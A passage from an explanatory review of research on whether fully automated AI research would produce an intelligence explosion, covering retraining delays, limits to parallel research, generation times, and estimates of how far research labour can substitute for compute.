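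For the abrupt case, Davidson built two spreadsheets. Both begin when a lab has just trained an AI that can do all AI research, and software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. In one, every improvement takes effect immediately. In the other, the lab keeps retraining its model, and improvements affect only the new training. These are the times until capabilities become infinite in the model, though in reality some other limit would stop them first:

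| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | With retraining, first run of 30 days | With retraining, first run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With a first run of 100 days, retraining makes the process take about three times as long. The gradual case differs from the abrupt one because the lab has been shortening its runs all along, so they are already short when research becomes ten times as fast. In the abrupt case, the lab still has a model trained for 100 days, and better training takes a long time to outweigh those 100 days. Part of the threefold difference arises instead because the spreadsheet with retraining leaves only half of the compute for research.

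Davidson's gradual estimate assumes that labs can spread training over enough chips, and he warns that the delay could be much longer if they can't. It also assumes that labs will choose shorter training runs, but so far frontier runs have grown longer each year, as labs have used efficiency gains to build better models. Faster research would give labs more reason to shorten their runs, because it reduces the maximum length at which a run is worthwhile.

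### Limits to parallel research

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that how much doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress must depend on how many there already are. For example, no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding, making and testing changes. Economic models of automated research usually assume instead that every doubling speeds up progress by the same proportion.

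Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the means of dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. If $R$ is the research effort available and $P$ is the most that this technology can put to use at once, the useful effort is

$$\min(R, P).$$

In AI research, $P$ is limited for two reasons. First, some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment requires something like faster chips. Second, researchers have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. AI copies may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their logs, but Trammell expects this to raise the limit rather than remove it.

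Once AI does all the research, $R$ could grow very quickly, and the outcome would depend on how fast $P$ grows:

- If $P$ grows at least as fast as $R$, the usual models hold, and progress can keep accelerating if they predict that it will.
- If $P$ grows more slowly than $R$ but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If $P$ grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't accelerate indefinitely.

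Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, to see when extra agents stop helping. Prime Intellect's agents mostly found the same ideas on that task, which hints at a lot of duplication, but they had no chance to coordinate.

Duplication should be less of a problem for adoption than for invention, because each agent can test a different published technique. A lab with enough agents and chips could test fifty techniques at once, but each technique would still have to go through a small trial, a large trial and a training run in sequence. Extra agents would therefore do more to increase the number of techniques in the next model than to shorten the lag for any one of them.

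Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the same limit using what he calls the generation time, the time taken by one loop of AI helping to build better AI. If successive loops took 12 months, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, infinitely many would fit into 24 months. If no loop could take less than 1.5 months, the first four would take 22.5 months, and after that there would be eight a year. Progress could still be extremely fast, but it would no longer speed up because of loops getting shorter.

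Some loops don't include a pretraining run. Ord's examples take anywhere from seconds (changing the software around a model) to months (improving pretraining) to decades (developing a new way of printing chips). He expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if the model stays the same. Chan and colleagues say repeatedly improving one model after pretraining might avoid the need for long runs, but that it is unclear how far this can go. This approach has already worked to some extent, since OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o with about the same pretraining loss. Ord suggests requiring frontier labs to report their generation times for pretraining and reinforcement learning, which would also give outsiders much better data on adoption lags.

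### Compute or labour as the limit

Trials need chips as well as time, so a fixed supply of chips could cancel much of the benefit of faster researchers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson sets out this objection with a standard formula from economics:

$$Y = \left[\tfrac12 K^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is compute and $L$ is the amount of research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 at the start. The number $\rho$ describes how easily labour can replace compute. If it is negative, the pace can never exceed $2^{-1/\rho}$ without more compute. With compute fixed, the formula gives these speedups:

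| $\rho$ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Estimates of $\rho$ from other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, and one for American manufacturing is −0.4. The choice of $\rho$ makes little difference if AI multiplies research labour tenfold, so the dispute is mainly about what happens when AI multiplies it a thousandfold or more.

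Davidson thinks $\rho$ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. The economic estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital only about doubled, and they count extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. More efficient algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

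Davidson responds to the possible objection that only experiments close to the size of the largest runs really count, and that these grow along with frontier models. He argues that over the previous decade the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer such experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can readily replace compute, but if it is below 1, the supply of compute limits how much progress extra labour can produce. The estimate was 2.58 when the paper counted all research compute, and −0.10, effectively zero, when it counted near-frontier experiments.

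The answers differ so much because the price of computing fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute as it got cheaper relative to wages, which suggests that it was replacing labour. But if compute is measured in frontier-sized experiments, its share of spending grew as it got more expensive, which suggests that labs couldn't do without it.

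The data also include only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, and warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the findings inconclusive and proposes that labs give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

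The Forethought interviews come close to that cheaper option. Interviewers asked the five researchers to imagine 30 copies of every employee, each working at 30 times human speed, or 900 times the labour. Most named the time and compute needed for experiments as the main limit, and their estimates of the overall speedup ranged from about 2 to 20 times. In Davidson's formula, those figures correspond to $\rho$ of −1 and about −0.07, which cover nearly the whole disputed range. Some estimates were for a single past project, which is more like adopting one technique. One researcher expected it to go 50% faster, and another expected 10 times faster. All five answered before AI agents could do much research, so they had no experience of working with them.

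Participants in a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* were more doubtful about a large speedup. They estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024, a threefold speedup. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among generalists with strong forecasting records.

Both sides of the compute dispute could be right at different times, because the value of a small experiment depends on how well researchers can predict large-scale results from it. Whitfill and Wu point out that if trials at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a lab could run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-sized trial. In the 22-month example, the lab could then skip the large trials, and the lag would drop from 9.2 months to 6.1. Automated researchers might find better ways to predict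 large-scale results from small trials, but some techniques show no benefit in small models. One interviewee doubted that training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4, would have improved GPT-2 at all.
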